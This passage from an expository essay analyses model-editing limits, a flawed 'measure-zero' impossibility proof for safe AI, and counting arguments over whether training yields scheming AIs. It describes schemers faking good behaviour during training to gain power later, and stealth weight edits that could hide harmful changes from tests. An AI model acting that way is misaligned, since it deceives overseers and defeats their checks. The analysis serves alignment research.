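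Hu and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-J repeatedly, and the model's confidence in unrelated facts declined until it forgot them. This is consistent with interference accumulating across edits, but it does not show whether many tiny overlaps or a few large ones caused the forgetting.

### Where the budget of 13 edits comes from

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, derives a maximum number of edits. The "Locality-Generalisation Impossibility" concerns a network that stores n features in d dimensions, with the ratio α = n/d above 1. "Generalisation" here means only that the edit fully changes the value at its target key, and "locality" means that it leaves the other features alone. Guo assumes that the keys are nearly orthogonal, with overlaps of at most c/√d for some constant c. The argument runs as follows:

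1. The edit has to change the target's value by an amount η.
2. Leaving the other n − 1 features unchanged puts n − 1 conditions on each row of the added matrix, and only d − 1 numbers per row remain free. If n is greater than d, the conditions cannot all hold.
3. A share of about 1 − 1/α of the features therefore suffers a leak of about cη/√d. The average leak per edit is cη(1 − 1/α)/√d.
4. If damage becomes noticeable when the leaks add up to a tolerance τ, the budget is τ√d/(cη(1 − 1/α)).

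Step 2 is correct if the other keys span the whole space. A perfect edit is then impossible for the same reason that no linear map can delete one feature and leave all the others exactly unchanged.

The number 13 comes from steps 3 and 4. For Llama-2 7B, Guo uses d = 4,096, c = 1.10, η = 0.87, α = 2.1 and τ = 0.1. The average leak is then 0.0078 per edit, and 0.1 divided by 0.0078 is 12.8.

Step 4 adds the leaks linearly, as if every edit pushed an unrelated value in the same direction. Yet the end of the proof assumes independent edits with random keys and describes a variance proportional to the number of edits, which means the total leak grows only with the square root of that number. Using this variance with Guo's inputs gives a budget of about 85. The budget also becomes proportional to d instead of √d, so it increases much more as models get wider. The table shows how much the budget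 changes when one part of the calculation changes.

| Calculation for Llama-2 7B | Budget |
|---|---|
| Guo's formula and inputs | 13 |
| Tolerance of 0.05 or 0.15 instead of 0.1 | 6 or 19 |
| c = 0.80, the value the proof gives for Gaussian keys | 18 |
| 11,008 dimensions, the actual width of the keys that ROME edits | 21 |
| Leaks with random signs | 85 |

A deeper problem with calling any of these numbers a ceiling is that they come from upper bounds on the total leak. The combined length of several leaks is at most the sum of their lengths, so adding the lengths gives the worst case. Markov's inequality, which Guo uses at this point, likewise only limits how likely a large total is. Such bounds can show that a small number of edits is safe, but they cannot show that a larger number does harm.

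Guo reports that ROME's observed budgets on four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2 7B, came within about 6% of the predictions. Guo set the tolerance at the level where the loss of trivia knowledge became measurable, which makes the close fit less impressive. For Llama-2 7B, the formula predicts that the model will retain less than 90% of 5,000 trivia facts after 13 edits with ROME, or 38 with its successor MEMIT. Guo reports that retention fell below 90% at about 15 and 25 edits, but the published averages cross that level at about 11 and 15. With ROME, the model lost about one percentage point per edit from the start, with no marked change at 13 edits.

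### Edits that respond to a single prompt

ROME's edits affect other prompts because the matrix it adds responds to each input in proportion to that input's overlap with the edited prompt. In *Stealth edits to large language models*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) instead give each edit a detector, an artificial neuron that outputs nothing unless the input closely resembles the edited prompt, so small overlaps have no effect.

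The detector compares feature vectors, the lists of numbers that a layer computes for each prompt, after rescaling them to length 1. It fires if the cosine between a prompt's vector and the edited prompt's vector is at least 1 − θ. Sutton and colleagues set θ to 0.005, so the two vectors must be within 5.7 degrees of each other. Near-orthogonality helps the engineer here, because the vectors of unrelated prompts are usually much further apart than that.

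How often other prompts fall inside it depends on the intrinsic dimension of the features. Draw two prompts at random, with feature vectors x and y, and let P be the probability that (x − y) · y is at least some threshold δ. The intrinsic dimension is

n = −1 − log₂ P.

Each extra unit of n halves the chance that two random prompts look alike. For points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, the formula gives n = d when δ is 0.

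By the selectivity theorem, the probability that a random prompt sets off a given edit is at most 2 to the power −(1 + n)/2, where n is measured at δ = 2θ(θ − 2). The proof takes three steps:

1. If a random prompt sets off the detector with probability q, two independent prompts both do so with probability q².
2. Both of their vectors are then within 5.7 degrees of the edited prompt's vector, so they are within about 11.5 degrees of each other.
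3. By the definition of n, two random prompts are that close with probability 2 to the power −(1 + n). So q² is at most this number, and taking the square root gives the bound.

The proof does not require features to be evenly spread, so a measurement of their spread can replace premise 3 of the common argument. Sutton and colleagues measured an intrinsic dimension of 16.7 in layer 18 of GPT-J, so about one pair of prompts in 213,000 is that close. The theorem then limits false triggers to 0.22% of prompts. If the features were spread evenly over a sphere in the layer's 4,096 dimensions, the chance of a pair being that close would be less than 1 in 10 to the power 2,800. Real features are far from evenly spread, but they vary enough for the guarantee to be useful.

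Sutton and colleagues then made 10,000 edits at once in each of three models: GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Mamba 1.4B. At least 99.8% of the edits worked, although the researchers had excluded any that failed when made individually. No test prompt from Wikipedia set off a detector, and the false-trigger rate on other prompts from the editing dataset was at most 0.08%. These measurements are stronger evidence than the theorem, which covers one edit at a time and gives no guarantee for 10,000 edits, because multiplying a limit of 0.22% by 10,000 gives a figure above 100%.

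In a direct comparison, detector edits also affected other prompts less than ROME edits did. A single ROME edit raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on other prompts by an average of 3.6% for Llama 3 and 6.8% for GPT-J. A single detector edit raised it by less than 0.1%.

Because the edits are so selective, each one corrects a single prompt rather than a fact. Someone who asks the same question in different words may get the old answer, and Sutton and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. A looser detector would catch more paraphrases, but at θ = 0.05 (a cone of 18 degrees), the guaranteed upper limit on the rate of false triggers rises to around 10% or more in most layers. Sutton and colleagues also warn that someone with access to a model's weights could use such edits to hide a harmful change from ordinary tests.

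### From thousands of edits to millions

Editing methods soon exceeded 13 facts. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced MEMIT, which can write thousands of facts in a single pass. It spreads each change over several layers and balances the error on the new facts against the disturbance to a sample of existing keys. Repeated use, however, gradually damages unrelated behaviour and eventually makes the model unusable.

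*AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced a stricter way to protect existing knowledge. If K₀ is a matrix of keys to preserve, the method keeps only the part of each update Δ for which ΔK₀ = 0. For a weight matrix W, this means (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, so the values for those keys stay the same however large the edit is. The permitted updates form the null space of K₀.

This guarantee requires an exact null space, as *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes, and *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that there usually isn't one. The sampled keys extend at least slightly in every direction, so only an update of zero leaves them all unaffected. AlphaEdit makes editing possible by treating directions that the keys barely use as unused, so each edit slightly affects the keys. This leakage kept growing over 2,000 edits and was often greater than MEMIT's.

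Liu and colleagues' finding confirms step 2 of Guo's proof but also shows why the random-key assumption is misleading. Real keys are uneven enough to leave some nearly empty directions in which to place edits. If keys were spread like random vectors, with 2.1 features per dimension, even the least used direction would carry about a tenth of the average load, so there would be no such directions.

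The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false edits. The dataset's neighbouring facts have the same relation as the edited fact but a different subject.

| Study and method | Edits | Edits that work | Neighbouring facts right, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and Hariharan, AlphaEdit | 2,000 | 99.3% | 89.5%, 69.0% |
| The same | 5,000 | 49.0% | 89.5%, 49.5% |
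| The same | 10,000 | 69.4% | 89.5%, 52.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, MEMIT | 5,000 | 87.1% | 21.6%, 14.4% |
| The same | 10,000 | 0% | 21.8%, 0% |
| Liu and colleagues, BetaEdit | 5,000 | 89.0% | 21.6%, 15.1% |
| The same | 10,000 | 73.2% | 21.8%, 10.2% |

The two studies score answers differently. Suresh and Hariharan count an edit as successful if the model prefers the new answer to the old one, so a broken model scores about 50% by chance. Liu and colleagues require the new answer to be the model's first choice. They also make edits one at a time instead of in batches of 100.

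Suresh and Hariharan also tracked general abilities. AlphaEdit did little harm to Llama 3 8B up to about 3,000 edits, but the model then declined. By 10,000 edits, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1, and its score on a reading test had fallen from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its score on a test of whether it refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones held steady until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply.

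BetaEdit can make more edits before the model collapses because it adds a penalty for leakage and protects the keys of earlier edits. After 10,000 edits, Llama 3 still scored 57.4% on MMLU, compared with 60.1% in a separate test after 300 edits. When Liu and colleagues removed either addition, the model collapsed within 5,000 edits. Even with both, the model lost more than half of the neighbouring facts it had originally got right.

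Protecting every earlier edit also becomes harder as edits accumulate, which *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) describes as a growing set of constraints. Each newly protected key can use up one more direction, so the number of input dimensions limits how many edits a matrix can preserve exactly, but for a matrix with thousands of input dimensions, that limit is in the thousands.

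*UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy with up to 2 million edits, about 150,000 times Guo's budget. No weight matrix of ordinary size can store 2 million unrelated key-value pairs exactly, so many of these edits must share directions. This can work because the model only has to rank the right answer first, so a stored value can be somewhat inaccurate without changing the answer. However, high accuracy on a benchmark of edited facts is weak evidence that the model kept its other abilities.

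UltraEdit rescales the signals used to compute each edit, using their running average and spread over all the edits so far. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that performance collapsed without this rescaling in runs of 20,000 edits on Llama 3 8B. They also proved that if the statistics of the edits drift less and less over time, the rescaling makes updates nearly perpendicular to one another and keeps their size bounded.

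Ma and colleagues found that the second half of a sequence of edits worked better when the first half preceded it than when it was run alone. They attribute this to the running statistics, which become more accurate as edits accumulate. If each edit used up part of a fixed capacity, the early edits would have made the later ones worse.

### Failures that overlap explains

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of overlap between keys in the same model, with the number of dimensions fixed. They compared keys taken at the last word of the subject, such as "Washington", with keys taken at the last word of the prompt, which is often "is". Prompts that end in the same word have similar keys. On Llama 3, with earlier edits protected in both cases, 96.8% of edits worked after 300 edits with subject keys and 54.7% with prompt-end keys. After 2,000 edits, the figures were 95.6% and 0%.

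Repeated edits to one subject cause similar trouble. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) introduces and tests RoSE, a method designed for this case. On Llama 3.1 8B, RoSE's overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 consecutive edits to 59.2% after 40.

The side effects of editing also suggest that the keys of related facts overlap heavily. After 2,000 AlphaEdit edits from CounterFact, Llama 3 8B's score on neighbouring facts fell by about 20 percentage points. After 2,000 edits from ZsRE, which tests edits against questions outside their scope, its score on those questions rose by about one point. If the keys were random, each edit would affect all facts slightly, whether or not they were related to it.

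### Failures that overlap does not explain

In Suresh and Hariharan's tests on GPT-J, 99.8% of edits worked after 2,000 edits, 48.3% after 5,000 and 97.8% after 10,000. Leaks that simply add up cannot explain these results, because accumulated damage would not normally undo itself. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the recovery was real or a fault in the evaluation.

A slowly growing sum also doesn't explain why some models break down completely. Feedback may be part of the reason. ROME calculates each change from the weights left by all earlier edits, so a damaged model may need larger corrections, which then leak more. The derivation assumes edits of a fixed size, so it leaves out this feedback.

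How well edits work also depends on the model's design. After 2,000 AlphaEdit edits, 48.9% worked on Phi-3 and 45.3% on Gemma 2, compared with 99.8% on Qwen2.5, a model of similar size. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Phi-3's merged weight matrices cause errors in the step that locates a fact, and that an extra rescaling step in Gemma 2 distorts the edit after the MLP. They also found that edited models often wrote incoherent text even when they scored high on the edited facts, though a bug in the published code may have caused this.

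An edit can also fail by changing too little. If a model learns that a university has moved from Seattle to Boston, its answer about the university's state should change too. In 2023, Zexuan Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE, a test of such implied facts, and found that editing methods which recalled the edited facts well failed badly on questions that combined them with other facts. Small overlap between keys is compatible with this failure, since an edit then leaves separately stored facts alone. But it doesn't predict the failure, because a model could look up the new city and work out the state from that. Whether it does depends on how the model reasons, which the angles between its keys don't determine.

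## The claim that safe systems have zero volume

In June 2025, Jasper Yao presented the Alignment Trap, an argument that alignment is impossible. Its geometric part concerns parameter space, where each point is a complete AI system, and makes three claims. The first is that safe systems have measure zero in this space, so a random draw would never produce one. The second is that training, which moves a system along a path through the space, almost never reaches the safe set. The third is that the safe set has zero volume even if systems are allowed a small share of errors.

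The argument requires both that the safe set be tiny (premise 2) and that random draws from parameter space be representative of the systems engineers build (premise 3).

### A one-neuron counterexample

Yao uses "policy" for the rule that turns a system's inputs into outputs. Each output has a harm score of zero or more, and a policy is perfectly safe if the score is zero for every possible input. Robust safety is supposed to add the requirement that every input lies at least some distance r from the boundary where outputs become catastrophic.

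The theorem is about ReLU networks, whose neurons output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The smallest such network, a single neuron, is a counterexample. If its input x is between 0 and 1, its weight is w and its bias is b, it outputs max(0, wx + b). If this output is the harm score, the policy is perfectly safe when b and w + b are both at most zero. This happens 37.5% of the time if w and b are random numbers between −1 and 1. Requiring a margin of r = 0.1 beyond both ends of the input range lowers the share only to 35%.

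Larger networks have the same property. If the last neuron's bias is negative enough, the output is zero for every input in a bounded range, and it stays zero when all the parameters change slightly. Such a network is useless, but the theorem does not exclude useless networks.

### Where the proof goes wrong

Yao's proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the robustly safe set has some volume. By a standard theorem of Lebesgue's, it then contains a point around which it fills nearly all of any sufficiently small ball.
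2. The safety margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest input, varies continuously with the parameters. At this point it is at least r.
3. Except in special cases, some change of parameters reduces the margin.
4. Moving that way brings the margin below r, so every ball around the point contains an unsafe system, however small the ball. This contradicts step 1.

Step 4 fails for two reasons. First, if the margin starts above r, a small enough change leaves it above r. In the one-neuron network with w = 0 and b = −0.5, for example, changing both numbers by up to 0.25 never produces harm. Second, even if every ball did contain an unsafe system, safe systems could still have positive volume. Every stretch of the number line contains fractions, yet the fractions have a total length of zero, and unsafe systems could likewise appear in every ball while taking up almost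 none of the space.

The continuity in step 2 supports the opposite conclusion. If one network has a margin above r and the margin varies continuously, then every network in some ball around it also has a margin above r, and a ball has nonzero volume. The margin can actually jump when a new piece of boundary appears, but the highest harm score over a bounded set of inputs can't, and the same argument works with that score. If a network stays strictly below the catastrophic level on every input in that set, so does every network close enough to it.

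Yao's shorter summary of the proof starts from the claim that the boundary between safe and unsafe systems is a surface with no volume. That is usually true, but it doesn't determine the volume on either side. For example, each hemisphere covers half the globe even though the equator has no area.

A safe set has zero volume if safety requires an exact value. If a pump were safe only when it delivered precisely 5 millilitres, almost any change to its controller would make it unsafe. Robust safety requires some margin for error, so it is an odd property to choose for this theorem.

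Researchers have also built regions of acceptable systems directly. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) start from a trained network and compute a connected region around it, such as a box, in which every parameter setting meets a specification. They make the region as large as they can and move any later update that leaves it back inside. Their tests include digits, photographs and hate-speech classification. The specification limits average error on a task, which they estimate from a finite sample, so the guarantee is much weaker than safety on every input. In one variant, they freeze the most important weights. The region then has zero volume in the full parameter space, but the network can still learn new tasks by moving within it.

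### What a path can miss

The second theorem, about training paths, assumes that the safe set has a dimension below n − 1, where n is the number of parameters. In a three-dimensional room, a given thread and the plane of an open doorway both have zero volume, but a fly will almost never touch the thread and can easily cross the plane. The path argument requires a set at least as thin as the thread, which zero volume doesn't guarantee, so the second theorem would not follow from the first even if the first were correct.

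Yao assumes as an axiom that the safe systems form a set of very low dimension, arguing that many safety constraints together confine them to such a set. Constraints that are equations can do this, since each independent equation typically removes one dimension. But "harm must stay below this level" is an inequality, which cuts away part of the space and leaves the dimension of the rest unchanged.

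Another axiom is that training paths avoid thin sets. An idealised training process that moves smoothly and continuously does avoid reaching such a set exactly, but it can get arbitrarily close, just as a marble sinking through honey towards the bottom of a bowl approaches the lowest point without reaching it in finite time. Real training moves in steps, which can land exactly on a target. If the loss is w², subtracting half the gradient takes any starting value of w to zero in one step.

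Even if we accept all of the theorem's axioms, it would still allow training to come arbitrarily close to a safe system. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a nearly safe system does.

### From zero error to small error

Yao claims that the safe set has zero volume at any error tolerance ε, where the error rate is the share of inputs on which a system acts unsafely. To prove this, Yao picks a stricter tolerance δ, for which the set supposedly has zero volume, and then treats the set for ε as part of the set for δ. This is backwards, because every system that meets the stricter tolerance also meets the looser one. The set for ε therefore contains the set for δ and could have any volume.

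The claim that safe systems have zero volume can't be right as stated. It would apply even to a tolerance of 100%, which every system meets, so the whole parameter space would have zero volume. The proof also assumes that the error rate varies continuously with the parameters. Under that assumption, if even one perfectly safe system exists, all systems close enough to it have error rates below the tolerance ε, and together they occupy a nonzero volume.

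Yao's own simulation also contradicts the extension to small errors. Among 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability of 1% or less. If the set of such policies had zero volume, random draws would almost surely have found none, yet Yao presents the result as support for the measure-zero results. Such policies are not even hard to find, since a thousand random draws have a 98% chance of including at least one.

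The simulation does not test perfect safety. It also uses linear policies, which may be a poor guide to large networks, where the share of acceptable policies could be far smaller.

### A million bits

Yao also gives a figure of 2 to the power 1,000,000 samples. Numbers this large come from counting possible functions. Suppose a system can produce any pattern of safe and unsafe outputs, and only the pattern with no unsafe outputs is acceptable. Yao concludes that the acceptable share is 1 in 2 to the power 2ᵐ, where m measures how expressive the system is. For m = 20, that is 1 in 2 to the power 1,048,576.

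The formula would be correct if m were the number of bits in an input, but Yao defines m as the number of different inputs, which allows only 2ᵐ patterns. With 20 inputs, the acceptable share is about one in a million, and reaching the larger figure takes a million inputs. Counting patterns also treats them all as equally common, but random parameters produce some patterns more often than others. For the one-neuron network with inputs 0 and 1, one of the four patterns is safe, and it comes up 37.5% of the time instead of 25%.

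If the share really is 1 in 2 to the power 1,000,000, random search is hopeless, but training does not search at random. Suppose, for example, that a system has 1,000 parameters, and each must end up within 1% of its range from a target value. The acceptable region fills about 1 part in 10 to the power 1,699 of the space. If the loss is the sum of the squared distances from the targets, gradient descent can halve every distance at each step, so seven steps are enough from any starting point. With a million parameters, the region would fill a far smaller share of the space, but seven steps would still be enough.

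Real loss functions are much messier than this bowl, but language models are evidence that the same thing happens in practice. Only a tiny fraction of a large network's possible parameter settings produce grammatical English, and random draws would never find one. Training finds them routinely because it uses each wrong prediction of the next word to correct the parameters. An argument from volume alone would have ruled out fluent language models as well as safe ones.

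The parallel is not evidence that training will find safe systems, because grammatical mistakes show up constantly in training text, while a harmful response to a rare situation may never come up during training. Volume has no bearing on whether the training signal distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones, which is the useful question. The same question arises for counting arguments about the goals an AI might acquire.

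Yao's argument about learning uses PAC-Bayes theory, which compares the probabilities of different systems before and after training. If the safe set has a probability of exactly zero before training, and training supplies a finite amount of information, its probability afterwards is also zero. This is correct, but it doesn't apply if the initial probability is even slightly above zero. If that probability is p, concentrating probability on the safe set takes at least log₂(1/p) bits of information. For the 0.372% in the simulation, that is about 8 bits. For a probability of 1 in 2^1,000,000, it is a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, which is tiny compared with the training text of a large language model, although the text must still contain the information that picks out the safe set.

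### If dangerous systems are rare too

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose an AI that only estimates the probabilities of statements, and they use rarity to argue for its safety. To be dangerous, such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and they expect very few predictors to do this.

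Both rarity claims could be true. A random network would probably fail Yao's test, since a single harmful output is enough to fail. It would also probably not be dangerous in Bengio and colleagues' sense, since its errors would be uncoordinated noise. Most of parameter space may consist of systems that are neither perfectly safe nor capable of much harm, and training moves networks out of that region in any case.

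Bengio and colleagues therefore add the premise that training does not systematically drive towards the dangerous predictors. To make this plausible, they require that training never reward a prediction for its effects in the world. Their bound on the probability of a dangerous predictor depends on this premise as well as on the rarity of such predictors, and they have so far specified parts of the design only as requirements. Yao's argument would need the corresponding premise that training does not drive towards safe systems, but safety training is an attempt to produce them.

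### Why exact safety might still matter

The best case for Yao's conclusion rests on the harm that rare failures can do, not on the geometry. Safety on every possible input is a very demanding target, but there are reasons to want something close to it. A system that handles a billion requests a day and fails once in a million will fail 1,000 times a day. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, likewise argues that rare failures can add up to a substantial risk at scale. Yao adds that a capable system with the wrong objective would look for the edge cases where its safeguards fail, so the share of bad inputs would understate the danger. The 186 policies in the simulation offer little reassurance by these standards, because they met a tolerance of 1%, while Yao thinks high-stakes uses may need one in a billion.

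A simpler reason to doubt that perfect safety is possible is that language models normally choose each word at random from probabilities that are never exactly zero, so in principle they can produce any text. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, point out that much alignment training only changes these probabilities, so harmful outputs become less likely but remain possible. For a model that samples this way, no parameter setting is perfectly safe, which is a stronger conclusion than that the safe settings have zero volume.

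A probability above zero can still be negligible. If each of the 100 words in a harmful answer had a probability of at most 1%, the whole answer would appear at most once in 10 to the power 200 attempts. Actual rates are far higher. Dutt and colleagues put filters around a range of current models and gave the filters increasing numbers of queries to find a safe response. The measured rate of harmful outputs fell and then levelled off above zero for every model and every type of filter. They detected harm with a keyword rule, so part of the remaining rate could be false alarms. A plateau over the numbers of queries they tried also doesn't prove that better methods would level off at the same rate.

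### The move from parameters to inputs

Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, shifted the claim from parameter space to input space, arguing that any network complex enough to be useful has catastrophic failures close to almost every input. This new argument doesn't repair the earlier proof and has serious problems of its own.

For ReLU networks, Yao counts an input as catastrophic if it is close to a place where a neuron switches on or off. The slope of the network's output changes there, but the output does not jump, and the change in slope need not affect the system's decision. In an example with 100 neurons and two input dimensions, Yao calculates that over 40% of inputs are "catastrophically unstable", but the calculation shows at most that they are near one of 100 lines.

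The general formula also gives impossible results. With two inputs and a distance of 0.001, it limits safe networks to a complexity of about 0.00003 neurons or parameters, so even a single neuron would be catastrophic almost everywhere. But a single neuron switches along one line, and at most about 0.13% of a disc of radius 1 lies within 0.001 of a line.

For smooth networks, the argument relies on a theorem by Hassler Whitney, which Yao takes to mean that almost every smooth function has singularities everywhere. Whitney showed nearly the opposite for maps of the plane, where a typical map has singularities only along curves (folds) and at isolated points (cusps).

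Yao also grants that training is biased towards stable regions of parameter space, and that real data occupy far fewer dimensions than the input space. These concessions considerably weaken both papers' geometric arguments, because they mean that neither random parameters nor random inputs are a guide to how trained systems behave in ordinary use. The remaining objection is that stability on familiar data does not guarantee stability on unfamiliar data, which is a real problem, but one of generalisation rather than geometry.

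Later critiques of alignment have mainly used other arguments. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) argues on philosophical grounds that no fixed statement of human values will stay adequate as AI changes the world. Großmann cites Yao only for a result about how hard verification is.

### Arguments that do not depend on volume

That verification result doesn't depend on the geometry, so the errors above don't affect it. Given any logical formula with m yes/no variables, Yao constructs a policy that acts unsafely exactly when the formula is false. Checking that the policy is always safe therefore means checking that the formula is always true. This problem is coNP-complete, which means a counterexample is easy to confirm, but no known method can efficiently rule out all counterexamples in every case.

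The result applies more narrowly than Yao suggests. It covers only error tolerances below 1 in 2ᵐ, which is about one in a billion for m = 30 and one in 10³⁰ for m = 100. It therefore does not cover a tolerance of one in a billion for a more complex system. Three billion random tests without a failure would establish with 95% confidence that a system meets that tolerance, provided that it later receives inputs like those in the tests, which it would not if an adversary chose them.

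Yao's information argument, that safety rules contain more arbitrary detail than a network can store, also does not depend on a claim about volume. Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* proves a different kind of information limit, on how much people and AI systems must communicate to approximately agree on a set of objectives. Once there are enough participants or objectives, no amount of computing power removes the need for this communication.

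Großmann collects further limits from computability and social choice. For sufficiently general systems, no program can always decide whether an action will cause harm, and no single objective can satisfy every reasonable condition for combining people's conflicting preferences. The computability and complexity results restrict what anyone can certify in the worst case. They do not rule out that a safe system exists or that training could find it, even if nobody could then prove it was safe.

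## Counting arguments and the fragility of human values

Two informal arguments resemble the argument from zero volume. According to counting arguments, most goals an AI could acquire in training differ from the one its developers intended, so it will probably have some other goal. The fragility argument is that even a slight error in an AI's values would lead it to create a worthless future. Neither relies on a theorem about high-dimensional space, but the disputes over them also concern how to weight the possibilities (premise 3) and how to measure a small difference (premise 4).

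### Counting the goals that fit

Joe Carlsmith sets out a much-discussed counting argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether an AI might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. He calls such an AI a schemer. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A model that doesn't scheme will score well only if it wants something specific, such as gold coins, something that nearly always accompanies them, or the reward itself. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips, staples or happiness, because behaving well in training would help it pursue that goal later. More kinds of schemer than non-schemer therefore earn high reward, so on this argument training will probably produce a schemer.

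This argument is harder to dismiss than the one from zero volume, which treated training as if it drew systems at random. Carlsmith grants that training finds models with high reward and counts only among those. But he doesn't accept the inference as it stands, because it depends on training being equally likely to select any of them. Factories build working cars even though almost no arrangement of car parts is one. In Carlsmith's numerical example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each training step can halve the number of remaining goals. A hundred extra steps would then cancel the imbalance, and a large training run may have more than a million steps.

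Training can favour one model over another only if they earn different rewards or if the procedure has some other bias, for example towards simple solutions. A schemer and an honest model that behaved identically throughout training would earn the same rewards, so only such a bias could favour one of them. Carlsmith thinks that scheming may require extra computation, which would bias training against it.

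Carlsmith is persuaded by the weaker version, the "hazy counting argument". There seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone has a good account of why training would avoid it. Carlsmith calls this argument "unprincipled and informal".

### Why networks can add

Belrose and Pope objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks can't generalise. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while one that has only memorised its training examples can do anything on new ones. There are more ways to memorise, so by this reasoning training should produce networks that memorise.

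Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. About 10 to the power 430 million functions fit all the training examples, and only about 1 in 10 to the power 185 million of those gets even half of the other sums right. The network still learned to solve problems it had not seen. Counting also implies that larger networks should generalise worse because they can represent more functions, but wider networks usually generalise better.

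Training can be unlikely to end at a bad solution even when bad solutions are numerous and close to its path. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Many of them lay close to the path that ordinary training took through parameter space, yet ordinary training reached 98.5% on new data.

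Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any. The resulting probabilities depend on how one describes the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random within the circle. Each method treats a different set of possibilities as equally likely, and nothing in the problem determines which method to use.

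Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network contains a separate goal that one could count, because they see a "goal" as a summary of how a system behaves. They put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting one argument for scheming can't justify so low a figure, so it depends on their other reasons. One is that scheming takes chains of reasoning that would be hard to fit into a network, which they regard as a collection of shallower networks. This reason is weaker now, because Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

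### Counting programs instead of functions

Some people replying to Belrose and Pope accept that counting functions gives absurd results but argue that functions are the wrong thing to count. A computer stores programs or parameters, and far more of these correspond to a simple function than to a complicated one, because the bits or parameters a function doesn't use can take any value. Suppose a program for addition takes 1,000 bits. A random string of bits begins with that program once in 2^1,000 attempts, whereas random answers to the 992 training problems would all be correct only about once in 2^14,000. This way of counting favours addition by an enormous margin, so it predicts that networks generalise.

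According to one reply in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, misaligned goals still outnumber aligned ones on this count, because the list of goals that includes "aardvark" and "abacus" is much longer than the list that contains only "helpfulness". All of these goals would fit the training data, since a capable schemer would give the right answers whatever its goal.

Another participant asked what counting adds once simpler possibilities are given more weight. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet one can be confident that the bias is near 0.6. The same participant cited a 2023 experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to run right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels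 was enough to fix this, although astronomically many other rules would also have fitted those levels.

The coin experiment partly supports each side. Training produced an unintended goal when the data didn't distinguish it from the intended one, but produced the intended goal when a little of the data did. However, the game-playing AI was far too simple to scheme, so the experiment can't show what happens when a model has a reason to behave well regardless of its goal.

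Both sides agree that a count needs a measure. Carlsmith notes that the space of possible goals seems infinite, so "more" has no meaning without a rule for weighting them. Defenders of counting reply that most goals are misaligned under every measure that seems reasonable. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* answers with an example from biology. Most possible DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would probably produce something without legs, but it is not hard to set up a selection process that makes legs common. The post accepts that counting gives some evidence, but less the further the count is from how engineers train a system.

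One defender of counting arguments used invented odds to show how the initial count and later training combine. The odds start with an extremely small chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly, rise to perhaps 20% after the network learns from human text, and reach perhaps 50% after further training. Even on this view, the initial count contributes almost nothing to the final estimate, which depends on how far each stage of training moves the odds.

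### What each side has to show

The disagreement is easier to locate if one writes the odds of a misaligned goal after training as a product:

(weight of misaligned goals ÷ weight of the intended goal) × (fit of misaligned goals ÷ fit of the intended goal).

"Weight" here means how strongly the training procedure favours a kind of model before the data have any effect, and "fit" means how well that kind of model matches the training data.

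Defenders of the counting argument need the first ratio to be large for the training methods engineers use, not just for random programs or parameters. They also need the second ratio to stay near 1, so a misaligned model must be able to behave well throughout training with little penalty.

Critics have to show that the bias which makes networks generalise also favours the intended goal over other goals that lead to the same behaviour in training. The addition example does not show this. A network that has memorised its sums fails a test with new ones. A schemer would pass, because it would have a reason to give the right answers. Good test scores are therefore strong evidence against memorising, but little evidence about whether schemers or honest models are more likely.

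### Leaving out boredom or leaving out the nose

The fragility argument is that an AI with a nearly right goal could still destroy all value. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, claims that several omissions from the goal would each be enough to do this, though not every omission would. A mind with almost all human values but no sense of boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend without caring whether either had happened.

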